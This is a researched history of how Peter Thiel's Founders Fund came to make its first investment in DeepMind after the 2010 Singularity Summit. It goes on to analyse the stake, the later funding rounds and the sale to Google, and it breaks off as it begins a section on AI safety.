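# Peter Thiel's First Investment in DeepMind and the 2010 Singularity Summit

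## Why did DeepMind's founders go to a futurist conference to look for money?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. Its first large investor was Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel, Ken Howery and Luke Nosek had started in 2005. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel in August 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference in the United States on the far future of technology. Thiel helped pay for the Summit, and the two founders went largely to meet him. Four books tell the story: Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Their accounts differ somewhat, but in all four the founders had very few other places to look for money.

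### What they wanted to build

The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. No such system existed in 2010. Time (2011) explained a few months after the Summit that the AI systems of the day could each master one specific domain, such as interpreting search queries or playing chess.

Many people who took AGI seriously expected it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument for this in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that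 man need ever make".

The singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that the future becomes unpredictable. The word comes from physics, where it refers to places, such as the inside of a black hole, where the ordinary rules stop applying. The science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge applied it to Good's scenario in the 1980s. In a 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that his fellow novelists had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not imagine.

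By 2010 the idea's best-known champion was the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy and found that it doubled every couple of years, a pattern he traced back to 1900. From this curve he predicted human-level machines by the end of the 2020s and the singularity in 2045. Even if the curve holds, it describes only hardware. Legg and Hassabis had each spent years on the question of what program to run on it.

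### Two routes to University College London

Legg, a New Zealander, worked at Webmind, a start-up also known as Intelligenesis and founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, gave a talk there in 2000. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formed around Yudkowsky that year. It set out to work on AI and later turned to AI's dangers. Legg and Goertzel later popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

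Legg then took a doctorate in Switzerland under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Università della Svizzera italiana, 2008), was about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal artificial intelligence. AIXI acts in an unknown environment and receives an observation and a reward after each action. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Then it picks the action with the highest expected reward across these weighted programs. No real computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider.

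Legg got a definition of intelligence from AIXI. He and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by adding up how well it does in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more. Human beings do not appear in this definition, so the human level has no special place on the scale, and a superintelligent machine is one that scores much higher than a human. The theory was respectable even though its subject was disreputable, and the Singularity Institute gave Legg a $10,000 prize for it.

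After his doctorate, Legg moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL), where he and Hassabis met in 2009. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that a talk Legg gave that year, predicting superintelligence around 2030, "caused the foundation of DeepMind". The likeliest candidate is "Machine Super Intelligence", which Legg delivered at Birkbeck College on 31 October 2009. The meeting's organiser, Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, put the audience at 50 people. The topics listed in the advance notice on Wood's blog, dw2 (2009), include AIXI, a version of it that a computer could approximate, and whether the brain could teach anything useful to AI builders. The last topic is whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea, which fits Mallaby's description of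 Legg giggling when a listener asked how to stop such a machine. The predicted date fits less well, because Legg's final slide sketched a scenario for the early 2020s rather than 2030. Mallaby may also overstate the lecture's role, since Legg and Hassabis worked at the same university.

Hassabis's background was in games. At about twelve he was among the best chess players in the world for his age, and in his teens he co-wrote *Theme Park*, a video game that sold millions of copies. After Cambridge he started his own studio, Elixir, to put early AI into commercial games. Its main project, *Republic: The Revolution*, was meant to have hundreds of characters with their own personalities, but the computers of the time could not run it. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, the team had to use upgraded machines for its demonstrations, the game came out late and cut down,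 and the company folded soon afterwards. Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had killed the company by demanding too much of his engineers.

Hassabis's reputation for persuading people carried over from Elixir to DeepMind. His colleagues called him "the Jedi", and he could keep a backer's support after a demonstration had crashed. He also brought a technical conclusion from Elixir. After writing the rules for game characters by hand, he no longer believed that such rules could lead to powerful AI. The brain was the working example of general intelligence, so in 2005, aged 28, he went to UCL to study it. MoneyWeek's *Demis Hassabis* describes his doctoral subject as the hippocampus, a brain region that people need for memory, navigation and imagining future events.

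Legg was also turning to neuroscience. In March 2010 he gave a seminar in Oxford. According to the abstract in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), neuroscience now offered "useful design insights for artificial general intelligence". The two men therefore agreed on the goal and roughly on the method by the spring of 2010.

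Legg and Hassabis at first disagreed about where to do the work. Legg thought they should work as academics. According to Metz, Hassabis told Legg that they could raise far more from venture capitalists than professors ever do from grant proposals, and could assemble the computing hardware faster than any university would. Legg eventually agreed. The weak point in the argument was the assumption that venture capitalists would want to fund them.

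### Looking for investors

Most investors would not have backed the plan. Legg later told Metz that AGI was "eye-rolling territory" at the time, and scientists were as dismissive as financiers. A prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his plan was "just nonsense", according to a passage by Mallaby quoted in The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future*. Even an investor who thought the science sound could have good reason to decline, because the plan was a poor fit for venture capital. A venture fund usually has about ten years to return money to its investors. Hassabis had no product in mind, and Mallaby reckons that the first one was clearly more than a decade away.

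Being in London made it harder to raise money, though the evidence for this is thinner than the retellings suggest. In Mallaby's best story about it, a self-described venture capitalist took Hassabis to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. But that happened in the late 1990s, when Hassabis was raising money for Elixir, so it is weak evidence about London in 2010.

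The founders did find one backer in England, David Gammon, an angel investor who put his own money into young companies. He was ready to invest in 2010 but wanted his family's approval first, so Hassabis and Suleyman went to his home and pitched to his wife, an artist, and their three sons. Gammon warned Hassabis that he would lose the youngest son's vote if he could not explain the idea to the boy. The family voted unanimously to invest. Gammon also had an unusual motive. He told Mallaby that AGI had "a deeply religious aspect" and was really a search for God's algorithm.

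Mallaby has said that when Hassabis reached Thiel there was "no plan B", and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest. Gammon is a counterexample, and Hassabis told Mallaby that he "couldn't have got this off the ground" without him. It is more defensible to say that nobody else in sight was likely to pay for a laboratory full of scientists. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' notice of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), so his account may reflect Hassabis's memory, and founders tend to remember their early fundraising as lonelier than it was. Still, one investor put the decision to a vote that included a fourteen-year-old, which is fair evidence that the founders had few other options.

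### Why Thiel

Thiel had made his fortune as a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook. He met Yudkowsky in 2005 and became the Singularity Institute's best-known donor. In 2006 he, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, which the institute ran every year until 2012. By the autumn of 2009 Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000, according to *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), a Forbes report on that year's Summit.

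His own talk there shows why he cared. Thiel told the audience that the singularity was the most important economic, political and technological question of all, and he based his argument on the financial crisis. Credit is a claim on the future, he reasoned, because a bank lends when it expects the borrower to be able to pay back more later. If credit collapses across a whole economy, people must have been wrong about future growth. Thiel concluded that the real crisis was one of technology. The economics is open to doubt, since credit also collapses for more ordinary reasons, such as bad mortgages, but somebody who accepts the argument has a reason to fund AI research that most investors lack. In an interview in the summer of 2010 he went further and said of the singularity that there was "no good future in which it doesn't happen". He was funding an institute concerned with the dangers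 of AI, but he seems to have worried at least as much that AI would never arrive.

Thiel also liked investments that other people thought foolish. Venture capital returns come mostly from a few enormous successes, so a fund can do well from bets that will probably fail, provided that the rare winner is big enough and rivals have not already bid up the price. Shortform (2026), summarising Mallaby's conversation with Ferriss, says that Thiel encouraged his partners at Founders Fund to think this way when most people saw AI as a dead end. AGI's low standing, a reason for nearly every other investor to stay out, could therefore count in DeepMind's favour at Founders Fund.

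Few other rich people had declared their interest in the singularity as openly as Thiel. *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 Scientific American column attacking Kurzweil's ideas, named Thiel among Kurzweil's admirers and mentioned that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had helped Kurzweil set up a "Singularity University". The column was meant to warn readers, but it also identified rich people whom founders could have asked for money.

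Legg already knew people in this circle. Thiel spoke at the 2009 Summit, as did Goertzel, who had once employed Legg, and Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had advised Legg on his thesis. Yudkowsky was also on the programme. In 2010 Legg and Hassabis both got speaking slots, which gave them a chance to meet Thiel, and they were introduced to him at a reception in his home.

### The Summit

The 2009 Summit in New York drew more than 800 people, at $498 for a weekend ticket. Kurzweil came on stage to wild applause, and Michael Vassar, the institute's president, said that humans after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today. Two hedge-fund managers told Myers over lunch that they had flown in from London because the subject was vital to their long-term investments. Working computer scientists mostly stayed away. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley who did not attend,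 said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

In August 2010 the Summit filled a conference hall at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco for two days. Time called the atmosphere "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". The speakers included neuroscientists, a professor of emergency medicine, an expert on the minds of grey parrots and the stage magician James Randi. An android chatted with visitors in a corner, and campaigners for self-governing settlements at sea handed out pamphlets. After AI, people talked most about how to live much longer, perhaps for ever. The biologist Dennis Bray dissented, arguing on stage that living cells can take on so many different chemical states that digital machines look crude by comparison.

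Hassabis did not really belong to this crowd. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, a report from the Summit, quotes him on his plan for "an interdisciplinary lab" of computer scientists and neuroscientists, and on the "amazing breakthroughs" he expected by 2020. He said he was interested in the singularity but was not a believer. He found the whole thing "a bit Californian", and he thought AI was so far from being dangerous that it was too early to analyse its possible dangers.

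## What happened at the summit and at Thiel's house?

The 2010 Singularity Summit took place on the weekend of 14 and 15 August. The Singularity Institute's announcement, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), gave top billing to Kurzweil and the magician Randi. Hassabis and Legg were two of the less famous names among more than twenty speakers. The ballroom had 1,100 seats, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2010). The organisers filmed the talks, so the public part of the founders' weekend is easy to check. Their conversations with Thiel are harder to establish, because the evidence is what a handful of people remembered years later, and some of the published accounts draw on one another.

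### The talks

The first day opened with human evolution and its similarity to the scientific method, according to a preview on We Blog the World. Hassabis spoke that Saturday. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the title of his talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". In *DeepMind and Google*, the journalist Hal Hodson (2019) describes him walking to the podium as if controlling his nerves, and stalling for a moment before he said "AGI". Hodson suggests that Hassabis had just heard himself state his ambition out loud, though it may have been ordinary stage fright.

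Hassabis had made this argument two days earlier in an interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). IBM and the Swiss university EPFL both had projects that modelled brain cells and their connections, and Hassabis reckoned that this method was at least 50 years away from AGI. But he also thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain". He wanted to find out what algorithm the brain uses for a task, and then write a program that carries it out in whatever way suits a silicon chip, without copying the brain's wiring.

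His main example was the step from perception to concepts. A person who sees a photograph of a city also knows what a city is, and can judge how tall or heavy the things in the picture are. Hassabis said that machine learning had no good algorithm for getting from the image to this knowledge. Brains can do this, so his colleagues at UCL were using brain scans and recordings from single cells to find out how.

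Hassabis thought the best existing model for this kind of work was HMAX, a visual recognition system from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT. HMAX alternates between two operations that neuroscientists had found in the visual system. It looks for a pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and then keeps only the strongest response from each small neighbourhood of the image, so it can still recognise an object that has moved a little. The example was outdated by 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, learned its own pattern detectors from labelled photographs. Millicosm dates the modern run of AI successes from AlexNet. Hassabis was right that researchers should work on learning abstract features, but the breakthrough relied much less on new neuroscience than he expected.

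Legg spoke on the Sunday, on "Universal measures of intelligence". This was the subject of his work with Hutter, and their definition fits on one line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can generate the environment, so simple environments have a small K and a large weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The sum runs over every computable environment, so an agent has to do fairly well in many of them to get a high score. A chess program that plays perfectly but can do nothing else gets a very low score, because chess has a tiny weight.

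Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that generates one. A tester has to pick a sample of environments and hope that it is representative. Legg's definition of success, which made no reference to brains, was still useful to people who were about to start a company without a product, because it gave them a way to think about whether they were making progress. Hassabis had a guess about how to achieve success as Legg defined it.

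A small audience watched the recordings online. One LessWrong commenter complained that the camera kept showing Hassabis while he was explaining his slides, and another thought his talk was the best of those posted.

Hassabis appeared in The Kurzweil Library's interview as a research fellow at UCL, with no mention of a company. That fits Parmy Olson's statement on the podcast Keen On America (2024) that the founders were very secretive at the beginning. Legg told her that they felt unable to discuss AGI on UCL's premises, so they talked over lunch at Carluccio's, an Italian restaurant around the corner. The Summit was one of the few places where the founders could describe the science openly, and they kept the business proposal for Thiel.

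### The bishop and the knight

Thiel gave a party at his San Francisco home, and Hassabis arrived having planned how to start a conversation with him. Hassabis told Thiel that the best chess players understand the particular strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces have the same value. The New York Times described the scene in December 2023, and Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) retells it.

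Players usually count a bishop and a knight as worth about three pawns each. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move but never leaves the colour it starts on. A knight moves only a short distance but can jump over other pieces and eventually reach any square. Which one is better depends on the position, so a player trading one for the other has to judge what kind of game will follow. Any club player knows this, and Thiel was a strong player. The remark presumably worked because it started a conversation about something he enjoyed, with a stranger who had not yet asked him for money.

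Hassabis told the Times that he had been "preparing for that meeting for a year" and chose chess because he knew Thiel loved it. He probably rounded up to a year. Mallaby traces DeepMind to a lecture that Legg gave in 2009, and if that was the Birkbeck lecture of 31 October, it came only nine and a half months before the Summit. Hassabis could have been thinking about Thiel before he and Legg had a company in mind, but rounding is the simpler explanation.

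Mallaby told the story a little differently at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, made his remark about chess there, and was invited to Thiel's house for the following day. Mallaby was condensing a long book for a live audience and may have merged the party with the conference. In both his account and the Times's, Hassabis talked about chess one day and made his pitch the next.

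This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Hagey credits Metz for part of her scene in *The Optimist*, and Metz is a technology correspondent for the New York Times, so both books and the newspaper article may draw on the same reporting. Mallaby did his own interviews, but his main subject was Hassabis, who was also the Times's source for the year of preparation. Mallaby also talked to Thiel, but the remarks from Thiel that he has repeated in interviews are about Hassabis's character, not the chess. The details about the bishop and the knight seem to come only from Hassabis, whom the story flatters. Still, the story is easy to believe, since Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and had flown from London largely to meet Thiel.

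### Who introduced them

Hassabis still needed an introduction to Thiel. Millicosm, following Mallaby's book, writes that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) confirm that their institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to "their first major funder" at a conference it had organised.

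This is some of the better evidence about the weekend, because it comes from the people who made the introduction and they are not boasting. They list it among the results of their work that they now view with "ambivalence or regret". People can exaggerate their part in events they regret, but the account fits the circumstances, since Legg was well placed to ask for a favour. He had worked at Webmind when Yudkowsky spoke there in 2000, and he had since won the institute's prize. At the Summit, he and Yudkowsky sat on the same panel, "Narrow and General Intelligence", with Goertzel and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby.

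Hassabis deserves the credit for turning a party conversation into an appointment, but he was new to this circle and got into the conversation through people Legg had known, or known of, for ten years. Short versions of the story usually include the chess but leave out the introductions, which makes the meeting look like Hassabis's work alone.

### The pitch

The founders made their real proposal at the second meeting. No transcript exists, so the best guide to its scientific content is the two talks from the same weekend. In those talks, the proposal was to build AGI by borrowing the brain's algorithms and to judge the result by how well it copes with many different tasks.

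Hassabis started a company partly because he needed computing power. The computers of 2010 were far too weak for what he and Legg wanted to build, so their plan also depended on computers continuing to improve. Thiel had been seeing Kurzweil's charts of falling computing costs for years and would have needed little persuading that the improvement would continue.

It is less certain that they talked to Thiel about games. Games suited both founders. Hassabis had played and written them since childhood, and Legg could use a collection of video games as a ready-made sample of environments, with each game's score serving as the reward. DeepMind later chose old Atari games as its first big test, and in December 2013 it showed a program playing *Breakout* at a leading machine-learning conference. The founders were therefore probably already thinking about games in 2010, though this evidence comes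 from three years later.

They had no product to offer. Partners at Founders Fund pressed Hassabis about this in later rounds, and he told Mallaby that the question exasperated him. In his view, AGI would change every product or make it obsolete, so anyone who asked which one he planned to sell had not understood what AGI meant. This is a reasonable argument about how large the payoff could be, but it does not help an investor tell in the meantime whether the company is making progress. Without customers, DeepMind had no sales revenue, and Thiel lacked the evidence they would have given him that the technology worked.

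Accounts differ on who made the pitch. According to Business Insider India's summary of the Times, Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman. Mallaby, at the Council on Foreign Relations, mentioned only Hassabis. According to Millicosm, Hassabis and Legg travelled to America to look for money, and Yudkowsky and Soares also name those two.

It is a little more likely than not that Hassabis and Legg went to the meeting without Suleyman. Of these accounts, only the Times's puts him there, and a reporter writing in 2023 could easily have listed all three founders out of habit. He was also not one of the Summit's speakers. There would have been good reasons to bring him, though. He was a friend of Hassabis's brother, he had once played in a Las Vegas poker tournament with both brothers, and Olson says that he had already co-founded another company. Former colleagues told her that he could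 persuade people to join DeepMind within twenty minutes.

### London

Thiel's main objection was to the company's location. In a 2017 talk quoted by Business Insider India, Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and perhaps not even outside the West Coast. Thiel thought that nobody could build a big, successful technology company anywhere but Silicon Valley. According to AI Book Review's write-up of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he compared investing in AI in Britain to investing in Cambodia. When Mallaby told the story to Ferriss, he named Somalia instead and said the other partners shared the view. The accounts agree on Thiel's attitude, but his exact words are uncertain.

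A venture capitalist may prefer nearby companies because their founders are easier to advise and their problems are easier to spot early. Those reasons should have carried little weight with Thiel, however. According to a passage from Mallaby's book that Ferriss read out, Thiel doubted that sitting on boards was a good use of his partners' time and thought start-ups should be left to succeed or fail on their own. His objection to London makes more sense as a belief that it lacked Silicon Valley's experienced engineers, later-stage investors and ambition.

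Hassabis answered the point about engineers by saying that DeepMind could recruit the best minds in Europe from London without attracting much notice. Silicon Valley had more talent, but it also had far more companies trying to hire it. He also wanted to show that somebody could build a company based on advanced science in Britain, and he told Mallaby that he supposed he was "rooting for the underdog". That personal reason would not have persuaded an investor, but it helps explain why he told Founders Fund that he was not going to move to California.

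Luke Nosek was important because the other partners were reluctant. He had co-founded the firm with Thiel and had also worked with him at PayPal. He had pushed the firm to invest in Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and then to invest more, and by 2010 he was looking for the next Musk. Mallaby describes him as a "puppy-ish enthusiast" who took to Hassabis at once and would not give up on him. When the partners balked at the London location, Nosek offered to fly there for the board meetings.

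### Whose decision was it?

In his 2017 talk, Hassabis said that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". But he also said that the founders "eventually" convinced Thiel about London, which suggests that they did not settle the deal in one conversation. Both statements can be true if Thiel made up his mind quickly about Hassabis and more slowly about the deal. The investment of about $2 million followed within months.

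Thiel told Mallaby that "individuals tend to have one company inside them", and that Hassabis's was a company to build AGI. That was a reason for Thiel to like him, since a founder like that will not quit when things go badly, which matters a great deal in a project with no product for a decade. The rule fits Hassabis imperfectly because he had already founded a games studio, Elixir, which failed, but Thiel could have regarded Elixir as an early attempt at the same thing.

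Mallaby gave Nosek a much larger part when he spoke to Ferriss. In this account, Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and Nosek "got Founders Fund across the line". The interview setting may have influenced this emphasis, because Ferriss had asked specifically about Nosek, whom he admires and thinks underrated, and had himself once invested in Founders Fund. At the Council on Foreign Relations, where nobody asked about Nosek, Mallaby left him out and said Hassabis got the money from Thiel.

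Most venture partnerships vote on investments. Thiel thought voting produces a portfolio of companies that nobody objects to, so he encouraged each partner at the firm to act on his own conviction. Nosek therefore should not have needed to win over the whole firm. But Thiel was its best-known founder, and a partner would think twice before ignoring his doubts about London.

The deal probably needed both Thiel and Nosek. Without Thiel's interest, the founders would not have had a second meeting, and without Nosek, the firm might well have dropped the deal because DeepMind was in London. Mallaby told Ferriss that the two men "jointly" recognised what Hassabis was. Nosek kept his promise to travel to London for the board meetings. According to Mallaby, he came back very excited, but his partners, who had not attended, remained sceptical.

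## How much did Founders Fund invest, and what did it get?

Founders Fund probably paid about $2.25 million for about 30% of DeepMind. Neither number is certain, because published accounts give different sums in different currencies. Most of the disagreement seems to come from confusing the fund's own investment with the whole funding round.

### The first cheque

The New York Times reported in 2023 that Founders Fund invested $2.25 million. Hagey gives the same figure, probably from the same reporting. Mallaby gives about $2 million for half the company, which could be the same sum rounded down. The blog post *Two great recent startup stories* gives £2 million in February 2011, in a table its author compiled from UK company filings. The pound was worth about $1.60 then, so this was about $3.2 million, which is too much to be a rounding of $2.25 million.

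The simplest explanation is that £2 million was the whole round and $2.25 million, or about £1.4 million, was the fund's part. Other investors would then have supplied about £600,000. David Gammon, the English angel investor, was probably one of them. Companies House, the official UK company register, lists him as a director from 23 February 2011 (*Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*). DeepMind issued the first round's shares two days later.

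Filings at Companies House also help to separate the agreement from the payment. Thiel may have decided in August 2010 to invest, as Hassabis recalled, but the company did not exist until 23 September, when lawyers registered it under a placeholder name, Friars 2022 Limited. It became DeepMind Technologies on 15 November, and by 8 December Hassabis had replaced the original director. The company issued some new shares and split its existing ones on 22 December. It issued the first round's shares on 25 February 2011, more than six months after the Summit.

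*Timeline of DeepMind*, a secondary chronology, puts the funding on 1 February instead. That may be a default date from a source that gave only the month. The chronology also names Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, alongside Founders Fund. Horizons did invest in DeepMind, but the entry may have merged two rounds. Some accounts call the round "seed" and others "Series A". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested only in the later rounds, used "series A" in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

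Founders Fund had raised a third fund of $250 million in 2010, according to the encyclopedia article *Founders Fund*, and this investment was less than 1% of it. The partners could therefore afford to let Nosek go ahead even if they doubted Hassabis's plan and the company's London location.

### A half or a third?

Mallaby's claim that Founders Fund got half of DeepMind is harder to accept than his $2 million figure. Investors can value a company before or after their own money goes in, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The $2 million bought half of DeepMind if the company was worth $4 million after the investment (the post-money valuation), but only a third if it was worth $4 million before the investment and therefore $6 million after.

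Judging by the number of shares, Founders Fund probably owned closer to a third of DeepMind than half. The fund had 2,471,998 shares in September 2011, according to the annual return that DeepMind filed with Companies House. The three founders had 5,039,683 between them when they sold to Google in 2014. If they had the same number in 2011, the fund owned at most 33% of the company, and less once shares held by Gammon and any others are counted. For the fund to have owned half, the founders would have had to more than double their holdings after 2011, while the company was also selling shares to new investors. Founders sometimes receive extra shares through options, but rarely on that scale.

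If Founders Fund paid £1.4 million for its shares, the price was about 57 pence each, and the whole £2 million round bought about 3.5 million shares. Founders Fund would then have owned about 29% of DeepMind, and all the first-round investors together about 41%. DeepMind's founders would have held shares worth about $4.6 million.

These figures depend on the founders' holdings staying the same, but those holdings probably changed a little. Hassabis started with about 80% of the company, according to *Two great recent startup stories*, but by the sale he had only 68% of the founders' combined shares. If Legg and Suleyman received new shares in the meantime, the founders began with about 4.3 million shares. The fund's stake would then rise to about 32% and the investors' combined stake to 45%, and the founders' shares would be worth $3.9 million.

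DeepMind was therefore most likely worth about $4 million before the investment. If so, Mallaby's "half" could be a loose description of what all the investors got together, or it could come from treating a pre-money valuation as a post-money one.

### The stake at the sale

On 26 January 2014, Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* lists the shareholdings at that time, taken from an annual return. At a price of $600 million, those holdings would have been worth the following amounts.

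| Shareholder | Shares | Stake | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Everyone else | 6,876,188 | 41.9% | $252 million |
| Total | 16,406,358 | 100% | $600 million |

Thiel's fund owned 27.4% of the shares, more than any one of the three co-founders but less than their combined 30.7%. The article's opening claim that the fund owned more than all three is therefore true only if they are counted separately. "Everyone else" includes Geoffrey Hinton, whose laboratory built AlexNet. He had 13,126 shares, worth about $480,000.

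The $164 million is an estimate. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million, which would put the fund's stake between $109 million and $178 million. The calculation also assumes every share earned the same amount. Venture investors often hold shares with special rights, such as a right to get their money back first, and DeepMind changed the rights attached to some of its shares in December 2013. But a right to be repaid first would normally make little difference at a price this far above what the investors had paid.

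Founders Fund's first cheque, for $2.25 million, bought only part of its $164 million stake. The fund acquired 2,018,489 of its shares, or 45%, after September 2011, and paid much more for them. Dividing $164 million by $2.25 million therefore overstates its return, at 73 times its money.

The fund's shares from 2011 had fallen from about 30% of DeepMind to 15.1% by the time of the sale, because the company had issued millions of new shares to other people. At a price of $600 million for the company, those first shares were worth about $90 million, or 40 times what the fund probably paid for them.

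The fund's return on its total investment was lower still. DeepMind sold shares for about £5 each in its last round, in December 2013. If the fund paid that price for all its later shares, they cost about $16 million, its total outlay was between $18 million and $19 million, and it made about nine times its money in three years. The fund may have paid a different price for some of those shares, so that multiple is rough.

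### Who controlled the company?

Founders Fund also got a seat on the board for Nosek, whose appointment DeepMind filed on 11 April 2011. A board normally appoints the chief executive and decides when to raise money, so investors with a majority on it can overrule or replace the founders. An article in Pulse quoted a DeepMind spokesperson as saying that "the founders always held a board majority".

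The filings support this from 2012 onwards, but 2011 is doubtful. Hassabis seems to have been the only founder on the board that year. Suleyman was the company secretary, an administrative post that carries no vote. Gammon joined in February and Nosek soon after, so the board appears to have had one founder and two investors for most of 2011. Gammon left that December. Filings of 27 January 2012 list Legg and Suleyman as new directors, along with Tallinn, which gave the founders three of the five seats. Unless the spokesperson counted Gammon as an ally, or the company's rules gave Hassabis extra votes, "always" is an exaggeration.

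Under UK law, a company needs 75% of the votes to change its constitution, so shareholders with more than 25% can normally block a change. By 2014, Founders Fund and the founders could probably each do this, but neither could force through a decision without other shareholders' support. Founders Fund was the largest shareholder but had fairly little control, which fits Thiel's view that investors should leave start-ups alone.

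### The later rounds

DeepMind raised about £15 million in its Series B, issuing the shares between 28 December 2011 and 12 March 2012. By late 2012, Thiel had given up on investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book. DeepMind raised about £25 million more in its Series C in 2013.

The reviewer understands "too expensive" but finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012. "Too mainstream" makes more sense given the market for researchers at the time. AlexNet appeared that year and, as Millicosm describes, set off a race to acquire AI talent. Most of the public had not noticed AI, but large technology companies had, and they could bid up salaries and share prices. Thiel had been able to buy cheaply in 2010 because hardly anybody else wanted to. By the Series C a share cost about £5, roughly nine times the 57 pence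 the fund had probably paid in the first round, which also made his partners' question about a product more reasonable.

The accounts conflict on whether Thiel stopped investing. The LessWrong review says he abandoned further investment, and Millicosm writes that he "couldn't (or wouldn't)" supply the capital that DeepMind needed. But Founders Fund reportedly also joined the Series C without leading it, and the share counts partly support this. DeepMind had about 10.6 million shares before it issued the Series C shares on 2 December 2013. If the fund bought none of the new shares, it must already have owned about 42% of the company, well above its stake after the first round. That is possible if it bought most of the Series B, but it more likely bought some shares in both the Series B and the Series C.

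The accounts are compatible if Thiel refused to lead the Series C but his firm still took part. The lead investor in a round negotiates the price and usually puts in the most money. Existing investors often buy a smaller amount in the same round to limit their dilution. Hassabis would still have felt a lot like he was being abandoned. He had to find another lead investor, and anyone new was bound to wonder why the largest shareholder, with a director on the board, did not want to lead.

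### Why Hassabis sold

Hassabis ended up spending half his time looking for money in California, according to Millicosm. He hated it and decided he would have to sell the company. DeepMind had no revenue, its staff was growing quickly, and their salaries were rising because other companies wanted to hire them.

DeepMind was not about to run out of cash, though. Less than two months before the sale, it had raised about £25 million, the most it ever raised as an independent company. If the sale price was $600 million, an investor who paid £5 a share in December got about £22 a share in January. Hassabis seems to have worried about the years ahead, when he would need much more money and computing power than venture capitalists had so far offered.

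Hassabis's choice of buyer also supports this. Facebook offered more than Google, but he turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, according to the LessWrong review. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake, also tried to buy DeepMind, but it was doubtful that he could raise enough money without Thiel's support. Hassabis negotiated safety conditions as well as the price.

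DeepMind's later spending suggests that he was right about the scale of the problem. The company lost £54.3 million in 2015, including £44.3 million spent on staff, according to the accounts that Pulse cites. It had raised only about £42 million across its three funding rounds. An independent DeepMind would have spent less, since it grew from under 100 people to over 500 with Google's money. The LessWrong reviewer thinks OpenAI and Anthropic show that an AI company could raise enough on its own, though with difficulty. But those companies sought money later, when investors had seen much more of what AI could do. In 2013 Hassabis had a program that could play some Atari games, and DeepMind's largest shareholder thought the price was already too high.

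## Did the investment help or harm the cause of AI safety?

### What the founders and investors believed

Legg was openly worried about the technology he wanted to build. His 2008 thesis ended with a warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that people should prepare for it. In June 2011, four months after Founders Fund got its shares, he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

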